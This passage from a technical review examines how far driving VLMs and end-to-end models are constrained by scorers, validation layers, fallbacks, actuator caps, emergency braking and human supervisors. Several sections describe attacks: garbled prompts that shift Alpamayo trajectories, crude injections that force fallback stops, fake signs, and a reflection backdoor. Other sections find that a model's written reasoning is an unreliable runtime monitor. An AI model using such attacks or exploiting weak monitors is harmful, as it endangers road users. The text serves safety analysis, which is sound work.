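When it had only the two original trajectories to choose from, the scorer achieved about a third of the possible improvement over the VLM (0.95 points of 2.78). It evidently picked the worse trajectory fairly often, even though nobody was trying to fool it. On a newer version of the benchmark, HybridDriveVLA had a better overall score than ReCogDrive, on which the VLM version was modeled, but did worse on one safety measure, staying on the drivable part of the road (92.2 against 95.2).

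DualDriveVLA runs the VLM only when the scorer rates the vision-only trajectory below a threshold, and then ranks all 11 candidates. If the rating reaches the threshold, the car follows the vision-only trajectory. The system ran the VLM in about 15% of scenes, and its average delay was about 150 milliseconds, compared with 280 for the VLM planner. As in FASIONAD++, a manipulated VLM would have no influence in the other scenes unless an attacker could make the system run it.

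For a scorer that compares a VLM trajectory with one alternative $\tau_c$, and ignoring blends, the VLM's authority is

$$A(s) = \{\tau_c\} \cup \{\tau : \hat{s}(\tau) > \hat{s}(\tau_c)\}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the predicted score. This can be a tighter limit than a pass-or-fail check, because a bad proposal has to beat a decent alternative. But it depends on a neural network's prediction, and an attacker needs only a harmful trajectory that the scorer overrates. The scorer also always picks something. If every candidate leads toward a pedestrian, HybridDriveVLA selects the one with the highest score and has no option to reject them all. The threshold in DualDriveVLA doesn't fill this gap, since a low score leads it to run the VLM, not to stop the car.

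### What Waymo and NVIDIA disclose about their vetoes

A checking system with a veto can reject every proposed trajectory. Waymo's validation layer comes closest to this among the driverless systems described so far. According to Waymo, the layer checks each proposal against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the plan would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo considers the layer essential because engineers struggle to explain the decisions of a network that turns camera images directly into steering.

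The layer itself uses AI, combining reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, with reasoning that Waymo describes as inspired by generative AI. It may therefore recognize dangers that a fixed list of rules would miss, but engineers can't verify it as they would a simple Simplex backup. Waymo also says that its driving model produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which make it possible to validate plans during the drive. The component that produces the trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so the check may not be wholly independent of the VLM that feeds that component.

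Waymo's posts don't describe what the car does after a rejection. It could repair the trajectory, request another, pull over, or stop in its lane, and the model's authority would differ in each case.

NVIDIA runs two complete stacks in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to NVIDIA's launch announcement, its DRIVE AV software uses an end-to-end AI stack for the core driving and a parallel classical stack for redundancy and "safety guardrails". NVIDIA's product page places Alpamayo, its VLA, in the end-to-end stack and describes the other as a safety-certified perception and planning stack. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution. If so, the classical stack can produce its own trajectory, which makes it more capable than a checker that can only reject one.

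NVIDIA uses the name Halos for a safety program that extends from data-center training to the chips in the car, whereas Turing Post, citing NVIDIA's Kani, uses it for the classical stack alone. A car "with Halos" could therefore have many safety features without having one that can veto a trajectory. SelfDrivingCars360 lists automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning and blind spot monitoring among the rule-based functions in one Halos layer. Emergency braking could prevent a crash, but it wouldn't stop the car from making an illegal turn.

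NVIDIA's public accounts also differ on how the car chooses between the two stacks. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, described a "policy and safety evaluator" that switches to the simpler stack when confidence is low, as quoted in TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push*. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) instead reports, from a demonstration in San Francisco, that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path. Sarah Tariq, who leads NVIDIA's autonomous driving software, said at the demonstration that this path usually comes from the AI stack. A diagram in a Halos brochure from NVIDIA (2025) labels the alternatives "Validated E2E Plan" and "Fallback Plan".

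These could all be simplified descriptions of one evaluator, but taken literally they give the model different amounts of authority. If the evaluator goes by confidence, a model fooled by a fake sign keeps control as long as confidence stays high. If it compares paths, the model's plan has to beat the classical stack's plan, and the result depends on how comfort is weighted against safety. If the plan only has to pass validation, the model can choose any motion that passes, even when the classical stack has a better one.

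Ang and colleagues' results give some reason to prefer rules that examine the trajectory. Choosing between two planners from internal features gained them almost nothing, while scoring the trajectories helped much more. This is only a hint, because a confidence estimate isn't the same as those features.

NVIDIA also builds tens of thousands of monitors into its stack to detect errors or corrupted data, according to a company interview with S&P Global. The interview compares the monitors inside NVIDIA's models to error correction in computer memory. Such monitors should catch a faulty calculation, but they may not catch a model obeying a fake sign, because the model may be calculating as designed.

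The CLA's system is level 2, so its driver must supervise and can overrule either stack. The robotaxi version of the Mercedes S-Class will have level-4 software with the same two kinds of stack in parallel, according to Soares in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*. The rule for choosing between the stacks will matter more in that car because nobody inside will be responsible for correcting a bad choice.

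### Harmful motions that pass a sound check

A sound check never accepts a trajectory that breaks one of its rules if its information is correct, but a trajectory can cause several kinds of harm without breaking any of those rules.

A proposed turn can be legal and smooth but still lead toward the wrong destination. A route check could catch this error, but it would have to allow detours, since one reason to use a VLM is to follow road-closure signs on the planned route.

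Needless stops also pass the check easily. When a model issues a false "stop" command, the planner chooses the stopping point, but a model that writes trajectories can choose it to within a meter, perhaps across a driveway or just far enough into an intersection to block a bus. The model could also make the car crawl. Engineers could forbid stopping in certain places on the map or set a minimum rate of progress, although any such rule needs exceptions for real hazards.

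The check also can't detect some dangers, such as the fresh concrete behind the "road closed" sign. Waymo uses a similar example to explain the purpose of its VLM, in which a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes beside it are clear. The VLM can prompt the car to take another route or turn around. If a manipulated model proposed driving past the fire, a check limited to collisions and traffic law might allow it. Waymo's AI-based layer might recognize the danger, but Waymo doesn't discuss that case in its posts.

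The driverless Waymo that tried to get around police cars in San Francisco may be a real example. Its validation layer monitors every proposed trajectory but didn't prevent the attempt. The layer presumably accepted the trajectories that the car followed. Nobody has published its decisions from that drive, so it may also have rejected some proposals, leaving this maneuver as what remained.

Developers can add rules for each of these cases, but a rule for police signals needs software that recognizes those signals. The more of a scene the checking system has to interpret, the more it needs the kind of judgment that developers added the VLM to provide.

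### Forcing the fallback

The fallback adds only one motion to $A(s)$ in any given situation, but someone who can trigger it at will can also choose the situation, such as when the vehicle is in a tunnel, on a railroad crossing or in the only lane out of a fire station.

An attacker can force the car to stop with any unusable output, which takes much less control over the model than producing a trajectory that looks safe but leads somewhere dangerous. The prompt injection that made driving models answer "HAHA" in an earlier robustness test would be enough if the car treated the answer as a rejected proposal. A check that blocks every collision can therefore make a crude attack more useful, because the car predictably stops when the model outputs nonsense.

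The harm this does depends on the fallback. According to NVIDIA's safety report, a level-2 system has to detect a failure and return control to the driver, while level-3 and level-4 systems have to keep operating safely until they reach a "minimal risk condition". In its example of sudden heavy rain, the car hands over to the driver, or comes to a safe stop if it detects significant danger. Repeated handovers could catch an inattentive driver at a bad moment, and repeated stops by a driverless car would obstruct traffic.

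A second stack that can finish the trip is a much better fallback than stopping the car. If an attacker forces the switch, the car loses the VLM's help but still drives like a conventional automated vehicle. It would again treat a genuine "road closed" board as an obstacle to drive around. That is harmful, but usually less so than stopping in a tunnel, and this reduction in harm is the best argument for paying to run two stacks.

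Engineers can also make the fallback harder to trigger. Suppose every accepted trajectory covers the next three seconds and ends with the car able to stop safely. After a rejection, the car can continue along the last accepted trajectory while it waits for a better proposal, as long as its sensors find nothing new in the way. A single bad message then has no visible effect. The car needs some tolerance even without attackers, because a check that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejected one proposal in 10,000 and every rejection triggered a fallback, the car would perform three or four unnecessary fallbacks an hour.

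A sign can stay in view longer than that tolerance allows. If the camera can read it from 40 meters away and the car approaches at 10 meters per second, the sign stays in view for about four seconds, long enough for a 2 Hz model to produce eight bad proposals. The car could ignore the VLM for the rest of the trip after several rejections in a row. That would end the repeated stops, but it would also let someone with a printed sign switch off the VLM for many miles, including at the next real detour.

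## Driving end to end

In an end-to-end design, the model's trajectory goes straight to the controller. If no other component checks the trajectory, the model's authority is

$$A(s) = \{K(s, \tau) : \tau \in T\}$$

where $T$ is the set of trajectories the model can output and $K(s, \tau)$ is the motion that results when the controller follows $\tau$. A downstream check accepts different trajectories on an empty road and beside a crosswalk full of children. $T$ is the same in both places, because it depends only on the format in which the model outputs motion. Apart from that format, the only limits are those elsewhere in the car.

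### Waypoints written as text

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the Waymo research model that made this design well known. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemini to drive from three inputs: video from cameras around the car, a route command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions as plain numbers, optionally with its speed and acceleration. EMMA used no LiDAR, radar or detailed map.

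EMMA's output was also plain text. In one published example, the car is moving at about 4 meters per second, and EMMA is prompted for the car's path over the next five seconds. It outputs 25 pairs of numbers, one for every fifth of a second. The first pair, "0.83, 0.01", is a point 83 centimeters ahead and one centimeter to the side. The last is almost 32 meters ahead, and the spacing of the points implies that the car speeds up to about 8.5 meters per second. Other software then turns the points into steering and acceleration.

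Hwang and colleagues chose ordinary text to use as much of Gemini's earlier training as possible for driving. But text can describe any path. The format would not prevent "0.13" from becoming "3.13", which would put one point three meters to the side of its neighbors. A controller might smooth out a single stray point, but 25 consistent points that lead onto a sidewalk would leave it nothing to smooth out.

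EMMA can also write a rationale, in which it describes the scene, lists the important objects with their coordinates, describes their behavior, and picks one of 12 driving decisions, such as "keep speed, then brake". Hwang and colleagues found that once training had converged, it made no significant difference whether the rationale came before or after the trajectory. They suggest producing the trajectory first and skipping the rationale when time is short, though a rationale written after the trajectory can't have guided it.

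The 2024 paper describes several of the model's limits. EMMA processed at most four video frames, so it had little memory of what had just happened. The full model was slow, and a variant reached three runs a second partly by dropping the reasoning. Hwang and colleagues also warned that tests on recorded drives can mislead, since a model can pass many of them by continuing the car's past motion. Realistic sensor simulation, the alternative, takes a lot of computation. In one of their failure examples, EMMA planned to pass a motorbike with too little room. In another, it missed a distant oncoming vehicle for one frame while planning to move left.

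The most important limitation the EMMA paper acknowledges, for the question of authority, is that the model's trajectories are hard to verify. EMMA can produce a trajectory without first listing any objects or lanes, so other software has little to check it against. It can also produce those lists, and they usually agreed with the trajectory, but there was no guarantee that they always would. Waymo later publicly described a different arrangement, in which a separate layer validates each trajectory.

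### Acceleration and curvature from a second network

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models split the work between two networks. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLM that takes in two seconds of video from several cameras, the car's recent motion and optional text such as a navigation instruction. The VLM writes a short explanation, for example that the car should stop to yield to a pedestrian in the crosswalk. A smaller network, the action expert, then generates the car's motion.

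Each layer of the action expert can draw on the values stored in the matching layer of the VLM, and those values cover the images, the car's past motion and the prompt as well as the explanation (Kim, Son et al., 2026, *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*). Information about the pedestrian can therefore reach the action expert directly from the image, even if the VLM never mentions a pedestrian.

The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps:

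$$z_{t+0.1} = z_t + 0.1\, g(z_t, o, r)$$

Here $z_t$ is the unfinished list of controls, $o$ is the camera and motion data, $r$ is the written reasoning, and $g$ is the network's estimate of how the list should change. The finished list has 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration $a_i$ and a curvature $\kappa_i$ for each tenth of a second. Simple equations of motion convert these into a trajectory:

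$$v_{i+1} = v_i + a_i\,\Delta t$$

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \kappa_i v_i\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa_i a_i\,\Delta t^2$$

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \Delta t\,\frac{u_i + u_{i+1}}{2}, \qquad u_i = v_i \cos\theta_i$$

where $v$ is speed, $\theta$ is heading, $x$ is forward position, $u$ is the forward part of the speed and $\Delta t$ is 0.1 seconds. Sideways position follows the last equation with a sine in place of the cosine. NVIDIA's researchers had first trained the model on raw positions, but noise in the recorded positions often disrupted the training. Acceleration and curvature also gave better driving in simulation.

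This conversion rules out impossible shapes, such as a sideways jump like EMMA's hypothetical "3.13". The car can move only in the direction it is pointing, it can turn only while it is rolling, and each position follows from the one before. The equations don't limit acceleration or curvature, so developers also have to keep both within a realistic range. For example, a curve with a 30-meter radius at 15 meters per second needs more grip than a wet road offers.

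With that range in place, the car could physically drive every trajectory, but a trajectory may still be terrible. If a car is moving at 8 meters per second toward a pedestrian 20 meters ahead, and all 64 accelerations and curvatures are zero, the equations produce a smooth, straight path that reaches the pedestrian after 2.5 seconds. The equations don't include obstacles, lanes or traffic lights, so they don't rule out this path.

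The model itself has learned to avoid such paths, and the reasoning seems to help. Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. It ran in 99 milliseconds during road tests, fast enough for the 10 Hz rate of an ordinary planner.

### Which production cars carry such models

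NVIDIA's software reached customers in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to Electrek, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang confirmed in January 2026 that the CLA would be the first production car with the company's whole driving stack, "including the new Alpamayo reasoning capabilities". That wording doesn't establish that the car runs the same Alpamayo model that researchers can download and test.

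The sizes of the models suggest that it doesn't. NVIDIA lists Alpamayo 1.5 at 8.2 billion parameters for the VLM and another 2.3 billion for the action expert. The newer Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion. In a developer post, NVIDIA describes that model as a teacher that developers can distill into compact models for the company's in-car computer, which means training the small models to imitate the large one. The license lets carmakers sell cars with these smaller models, which need not drive much worse. On a set of difficult recorded scenes, the best of six trajectories from Alpamayo 2 Super was on average 0.911 meters from the human driver's path, compared with 0.916 meters for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano.

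Developers can also shrink a model by removing parts of it. Kim and colleagues cut 39.4% of Alpamayo 1.5's parameters without retraining it. The pruned model ran 1.37 times as fast, and its driving was competitive with that of other pruned versions.

The CLA most likely runs a smaller model related to the public ones. Test results for the public models are therefore a reason to test the car's version, but they don't show how it performs. The CLA also has a parallel classical stack, which the public models lack.

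Two Chinese carmakers use the term VLA for models in their cars. Li Auto, some of whose engineers worked on DriveVLM, began delivering a VLA driver model in 2025 with its i8 electric SUV. XPeng presented its VLA 2.0 in November 2025 and scheduled it for customers' cars in early 2026. XPeng says the model goes from vision to action without translating the scene into language. If so, there is no written reasoning to inspect when the model acts. Judging by their public announcements, neither company uses Alpamayo in its cars.

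All of these are driver-assistance systems, in which a person has to supervise.

### Garbled text and the resulting path

ReasonBreak provides the most direct evidence of how easily someone could disturb this kind of model. In tests on two Alpamayo models, Teymoorianfard and colleagues garbled the text prompt, which was only 29 tokens long, and left the camera images and the record of the car's motion unchanged.

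Teymoorianfard and colleagues tried up to 100 garbled prompts on each of 195 recorded samples. They counted an attack on the trajectory as successful if the trajectory's average error grew by more than a meter. These attacks succeeded in 34% of samples for Alpamayo 1 and 12% for Alpamayo 1.5, which had additional training by trial and error. Attacks on the written reasoning succeeded much more often, at rates of 84% and 42%.

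In the simulated drives, where the attacker couldn't search for an effective prompt, the rates were 72% for Alpamayo 1 (36 of 50 clips) and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5 (24 of 50). One likely reason these rates are higher is that small errors add up when each one changes the car's next position. Another is the lower threshold for counting a clip, which was that the car be at least half a meter farther from the recorded drive than in a clean run for four steps in a row.

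Half a meter may be harmless in a wide lane. With a threshold of three meters, the rates fell to 32% and 20%, but that is still 16 and 10 of the 50 clips, and a sideways error of that size would span most of a lane. Subtracting the error of a clean run removes the model's usual inaccuracy, but not the chance differences between runs that arise because the model starts from random numbers. Comparing two clean runs would show how many of the half-meter cases are due to the garbling.

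Collisions were less common than deviations. In simulation, successful attacks caused about three or four extra collisions for Alpamayo 1. In the recorded samples where an attack on the trajectory succeeded, the collision rate rose from about 10% to 16% for Alpamayo 1 and from zero to 11% for Alpamayo 1.5, though that 11% is only two or three samples.

Malicious prompts with correct spelling didn't make the driving worse, and their average trajectory error of 0.84 to 0.88 meters was slightly lower than the 0.93 meters with a neutral prompt. Garbling a malicious prompt degraded the driving about as much as garbling an innocent one. Perhaps the models learned little from the prompt's meaning because the prompt rarely changes, while strange spellings still disturb their internal values. An attacker who garbles text can make the car drive worse but has no obvious way to choose where it goes.

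Attacks also succeeded more often with longer prompts. With Alpamayo 1, attacks on the trajectory succeeded in 15% of samples with a 12-token prompt and 53% with a 51-token prompt. Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts navigation commands, and garbling those changed the trajectory about as often as garbling the main prompt. Adding more text inputs, such as messages from other vehicles, would probably make a system more vulnerable to these attacks.

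Input normalization, a defense that cleans up text before it reaches the model, roughly halved the success of attacks on Alpamayo 1's reasoning. It also made attacks on the trajectory less successful and added almost no delay. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who knows about the defense.

A carmaker could go further with little effort. If the main prompt never changes, the car can store it and reject any other version. Navigation commands could arrive as numbers from a fixed list, and the car's own software could turn them into correctly spelled words. These measures would prevent this particular attack, but they wouldn't limit what the model could do if a painted sign fooled it.

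### Can the written reasoning serve as a check?

A model that explains itself seems to offer a simple safeguard, since software or a person can read the explanation and intervene when it looks wrong. The Alpamayo-R1 paper lists "runtime safety cross-checks" among the possible benefits of text-based reasoning. This works only if the explanation matches the motion and is also wrong when the motion is wrong.

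In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's trajectory depends on its written reasoning. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model produce a trajectory from the edited version and the same camera images. For example, one edit replaced "nudge left" with "nudge right", and another deleted the text. Because a model might react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the camera images.

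The table shows the average movement of the trajectory on 349 recorded driving events.

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

Deleting its reasoning affected AutoVLA more than replacing it with different reasoning, so for this model the presence of text seems to matter more than the content. ORION, a fourth model, tested on different data, responded no more to an opposite decision than to a paraphrase. Alpamayo 1.5 responded most consistently to meaning. Even so, deleting its reasoning had no more effect than paraphrasing it, and rewriting the decision moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did, so the images evidently determine most of the motion.

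The link between the reasoning and the trajectory is weak but still dangerous, because an attacker who could change the reasoning could influence the car. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by about 2.1 meters, which would be more than half a lane if the movement were sideways. Someone reading the reasoning would still learn fairly little about where the car was going.

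The researchers also compared each unedited explanation with the trajectory that accompanied it. When AutoVLA's explanation described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. The path matched the explanation in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5, which is about the rate expected by chance, and in 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1.

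These figures may exaggerate the mismatch. The test checked which side of the car's starting direction the path ended on, so a car that nudges left around a truck, as stated, and then follows a bend to the right would count as a mismatch. AutoVLA's stated moves were also much larger, with the typical left and right endpoints about seven meters apart on the first dataset, so they were easier to match. But a monitor using this simple comparison would raise an alarm in more than half of Alpamayo 1.5's scenes with a stated direction. Engineers would have to compare the explanation with the car's movement relative to its lane, and then measure the false alarms again.

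Removing objects from the images gave a more encouraging result. When the researchers erased a truck or pedestrian that a model had named as a reason, the model's new explanation no longer mentioned it. So the explanations do respond to the scene, but the new trajectory didn't always match the new explanation.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions about cause and effect in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. How well a model answered had almost no correlation with how well it predicted trajectories. In a single scene, the researchers also gave Alpamayo 1.5 explanations that called for contradictory behavior, and its trajectory didn't change. Manalu and colleagues' larger test suggests that this result doesn't hold in general, but both studies found that the images dominate.

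Kim and colleagues' pruning work offers a more mechanical account. In the later layers of Alpamayo 1.5's VLM, the parts most important for writing the explanation are often not the ones most important for the trajectory. When they kept only the parts important for the explanation, the model could still write explanations, but its trajectories got worse. A damaged or tampered model could in principle also keep writing sensible reasons while its driving deteriorates.

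ReasonBreak tested the check under attack. Changes in the reasoning correlated only weakly with changes in the trajectory, and some large deviations came with almost no change in the text. A monitor that watched for strange explanations would have missed those deviations. There is weak evidence that it might sometimes give a useful warning, because shortly before six road departures by Alpamayo 1, the reasoning had changed considerably while the path had barely moved. But six clips are very few, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't establish what caused the incidents.

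Better training could make a model's actions match its explanations more closely. NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 for this and reported a 37% improvement in consistency. Yet even perfect consistency would not reveal that a model had misread the scene. A model fooled by a false "road closed, turn left" sign can explain that it is turning left because the road is closed, and then turn left.

A model's written reasoning is more useful after a drive than during one. NVIDIA suggests using it to find difficult cases in recorded data and to investigate whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. An engineer can spend an hour comparing the text with the video, but a check during the drive has to compare the trajectory itself with the surroundings.

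### Caps on steering and acceleration

Without such a check, the next safeguard is a limit on the commands sent to the car. In openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the main computer runs the driving network and sends steering and acceleration commands to a separate microcontroller, which blocks any command outside fixed limits. The microcontroller also stops accepting commands when the driver presses the brake. Its code is short enough for engineers to review in full. openpilot's usual network is not a VLM, but the microcontroller works the same way whatever produced the commands.

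The limits are meant to give the driver time to react, and they follow two international standards for driver assistance. As of 2025, openpilot could typically accelerate at up to 2 meters per second squared and brake at up to 3.5, with some variation between cars. Under its steering limits, the car needs about 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move one meter sideways.

Whether that time is enough depends on the driver and the road. A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane has 85 centimeters on each side, so it could cross the line in under a second. If the driver took 1.5 seconds to respond and the sideways acceleration stayed constant, the car would move about 2.8 meters sideways. This would be frightening even on an empty highway, and the car would crash if a truck were beside it.

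The caps prevent a violent swerve, a full-throttle launch and an emergency stop for no reason, but they can't prevent a motion that is dangerous because of its surroundings. A model could hold its speed toward a pedestrian without steering or accelerating, and slow drift within the caps can take the car just as far as a swerve. The braking cap also lengthens emergency stops. From 15 meters per second, a car needs about 32 meters to stop at 3.5 meters per second squared, but only 14 at 8. The cap protects the traffic behind from needless hard braking, but it also keeps the model from braking hard for a child, so some other component has to be able to do that.

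*GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo* (Walford, 2026) describes an experiment that applied caps of this kind to general-purpose language models. Three researchers connected the models to a Toyota Corolla through openpilot and had them drive a course of cones in a parking lot. Their benchmark, DrivingBench, let a model request camera images, set a direction, steering percentage, speed and duration, or stop the car immediately. If a command expired before the next one arrived, the car braked to a halt.

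The researchers added caps much stricter than openpilot's, limiting speed to 3.5 meters per second and steering wheel rotation to 100 degrees per second. The code triggered an emergency stop above 6 meters per second, and a person sat in the driver's seat, ready to brake. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the 134.7-meter course on its second attempt, in 5 minutes and 22 seconds. The next best model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 45% of the way.

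The speed cap did the most to make this safe. At 3.5 meters per second, a car that brakes at 3.5 meters per second squared stops in 1.75 meters, and a supervisor who takes a second to react adds only 3.5 meters. The caps did not help the car stay on the course, which it failed to do in most attempts. A carmaker can't use the same arrangement on public roads, because a car limited to 8 miles per hour would obstruct traffic.

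### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking can prevent some of the collisions that caps allow. It tracks what is ahead with a radar, a camera or both, and brakes hard when a crash is imminent. A 2024 NHTSA rule requires new US cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The rule as issued gives most carmakers until September 2029 to comply.

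These systems brake late on purpose, because drivers would not tolerate braking at every close approach. This works well at city speeds. Suppose the system brakes at 8 meters per second squared, starting one second before the car would hit a stationary one. At 15 meters per second, the car has 15 meters to stop and needs about 14, so it stops just in time. At 25 meters per second, it has 25 meters and needs 39, so it hits the obstacle at 15 meters per second, with only 36% of its original kinetic energy. A model that steers toward an obstacle can therefore defeat the system partly by speeding up first.

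Emergency braking addresses part of the collision class and almost none of the other three. It mainly covers what is in front of the car, so it may not help when the model turns across the path of an oncoming car, moves sideways into a truck or drives off the edge of the road. It is not triggered when the car enters wet concrete, runs a red light at an empty intersection, blocks a fire station or takes its passenger to the wrong address.

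Its protection against a manipulated model also depends on separate sensors. A radar can detect a stopped van even if a pattern on the van has fooled every network that uses the camera.

### The supervising driver

An attentive driver can notice far more, including that a light is red, that the car has stopped across a driveway, or that a hand-painted sign looks like a prank. A driver who knows the way can also notice a wrong turn. Without a trajectory check, the driver is the only remaining limit that can address all four classes of harm.

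A driver has little time to correct the car's mistakes. At 20 meters per second, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to recognize a problem and respond travels 30 meters before the car begins to change its motion. The driver also has to decide that the car is making a mistake, which is harder when the mistake first looks like normal driving. For example, a car that is going to miss a crosswalk stop looks the same at first as one that is about to brake.

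People also watch a system less closely when they rarely have to intervene, so a more reliable model can have a less prepared supervisor. In October 2026, Walford reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that a Tesla had struck and killed a pedestrian on Interstate 80 in California, reportedly while in Full Self-Driving mode, which requires the driver's attention at all times. The crash is a reminder that requiring a driver to supervise doesn't ensure that the driver will prevent a collision, though it isn't evidence of manipulation and its cause may have little to do with the driver.

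Showing the model's reasoning to the driver could make matters worse. If the screen reads "slowing for the pedestrian" while the planned trajectory maintains speed, the driver may wait an extra moment for the car to slow. Given how often Alpamayo's path differed from its stated direction, a carmaker should test for that effect before putting such text on a dashboard. Displaying the planned path would at least show the driver where the car is about to go.

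Driverless cars lose this protection because steering caps work by giving a driver time to react. *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) reports that the two companies extended their partnership on October 16, 2026, toward level-4 "robolimousines" with Alpamayo software and NVIDIA's Halos safety system. Those cars will depend far more on whatever checks the trajectory.

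## Influence that does not pass through the driving command

A downstream check limits how a VLM's message can affect the car, but the model can influence driving in other ways. Its output may arrive late, it may share a camera with the system that checks it, or it may supply some of the evidence the check uses. It may also have helped to train the planner before the drive. A safety case that covers only the driving command would omit these influences.

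### Late and missing messages

A message describes the street as it was when the camera took the picture. If the VLM takes $L$ seconds to answer and a new answer arrives every $P$ seconds, the picture behind a message is $L + P$ seconds old by the time the next one replaces it. In that time, a car with speed $v$ travels

$$d = v(L + P)$$

When a car travels at 14 meters per second (about 50 km/h) and its VLM answers twice a second with a half-second delay, the planner's information can be one second old, and the car moves 14 meters in that time. If an answer goes missing and the planner keeps the old one, the car travels another 7 meters before the next answer can correct it.

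Li and colleagues reduce this lag by running control more often than reasoning. The large model adds a camera frame to a memory of its internal values every 0.2 seconds (5 Hz), and a much smaller network combines that memory with the current frame to plan a path every 0.05 seconds (20 Hz). The memory is at most three control steps, or 0.15 seconds, behind. A car moving at 14 meters per second travels 2.1 meters in that time, compared with 2.8 meters if a command stayed in force for the full 0.2 seconds. These figures assume that computing takes no time, as in the simulator, which waits for each step to finish. On a road, the car would move another 0.8 meters during the 58 milliseconds that a typical step took.

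Even very short repeats affected the driving. When the small network ran on every second step and repeated its last command in between, the car completed 82.1% of the route on average, compared with 94.0% when every command was fresh. Fresh commands also reduced red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometer. But the car still hit other vehicles 11.2 times per kilometer with fresh commands, compared with 3.2 times for the original agent, which completed much less of each route.

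A planner can learn to handle old messages. During training, Li and colleagues removed a random number of the latest frames from the memory, so the small network had to use the current image to fill the gap. This added almost no overhead and reduced the network's average error from 3.7 to 3.1 centimeters, even in tests where the memory was up to date.

False information can still stay in the memory much longer than the 0.15-second lag, which measures only how soon new evidence arrives. The system clears the memory when the instruction changes, a notice arrives, a route segment ends or the history reaches its maximum length. The training clips were up to 40 frames long, so a memory of that length could hold a false sign for eight seconds, while the car travels 112 meters.

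The usual countermeasure is an expiry time. Every message includes the time of the camera frame it is based on, and the planner discards the message once that frame is too old. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) describes an urban navigation system that gives each request to the VLM a number and a timestamp. When a late answer arrives, the system can carry it out as it stands, match it to the closest path currently available, or use it only to bias the choice among current paths. If there is no valid answer, the planner continues alone and stops conservatively.

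An expiry time shorter than $L + P$ would leave gaps in which the planner has no message. For the half-second VLM above, the expiry time has to be at least one second, so expiry can't bring the distance below 14 meters. Expiry also makes ordinary delays more disruptive. If 1% of that model's answers arrived too late, the car would lose its guidance about once every 50 seconds.

The right expiry time also depends on the message. "Change lane left" should expire quickly because the gap may close. If "road closed" expired as quickly, an attacker could block the VLM's next answer until the warning lapsed, and the car would drive into the closed road. Engineers could keep the warning in force until the car has left that street, but a false warning would last just as long.

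Some systems make the message useful for longer. In *SOLVE*, the VLM plans further ahead than the faster planner needs, so part of its trajectory still lies in the future when the planner retrieves it. *SWIFT* (2026) uses a slow branch whose predictions cover the update interval plus the measured delay ($L + P$). This removes the gap, but the planner depends on a prediction made before the latest images were captured.

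An attacker can also cause the delay. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a long, irrelevant story or notice before the correct answer whenever a faint reflection appeared in the camera image. In one test, a motorbike's reflection lengthened the average answer from 177 to 229 words, or about 30%. If the delay grew in proportion, a half-second answer would take 0.65 seconds, and the car would travel another 2.1 meters. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the model, the reflection and the added text. A limit on answer length would stop the delay from growing, but since the story comes first, the limit might cut off the answer, and the car would still need a safe way to drive without it.

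### Shared cameras and encoders

A shared camera or encoder makes it more likely that the VLM and its check will make the same mistake. Suppose a false sign has a 10% chance of fooling the VLM and a 10% chance of fooling the check. If the errors are independent, the sign fools both 1% of the time. If the check makes the same mistake in 80% of the cases where the VLM does, the sign fools both 8% of the time. The check's overall error rate is still 10%, but it misses eight times as many of the cases where the sign fools the VLM.

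Developers share components anyway because doing so can improve planning, as *SOLVE* shows. Its encoder compresses all the camera images into 384 lists of numbers, which both the VLM and the planner use. In tests on recorded city drives, sharing reduced the planner's average distance from the human driver's path from 32.5 to 31.0 centimeters, and the VLM's from 29.0 to 28.4, compared with training the networks separately.

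By that measure, using separate encoders makes the planner 1.5 centimeters less accurate and requires computing power for the second encoder. That seems worthwhile to remove a common point of failure, though recorded drives can't show how many collisions the lost accuracy would cause. According to the paper, the shared encoder improves planning because training on the VLM's questions teaches it to keep objects that matter for driving and ignore those that don't. If it wrongly learns to ignore something, neither the VLM nor the planner can recover it.

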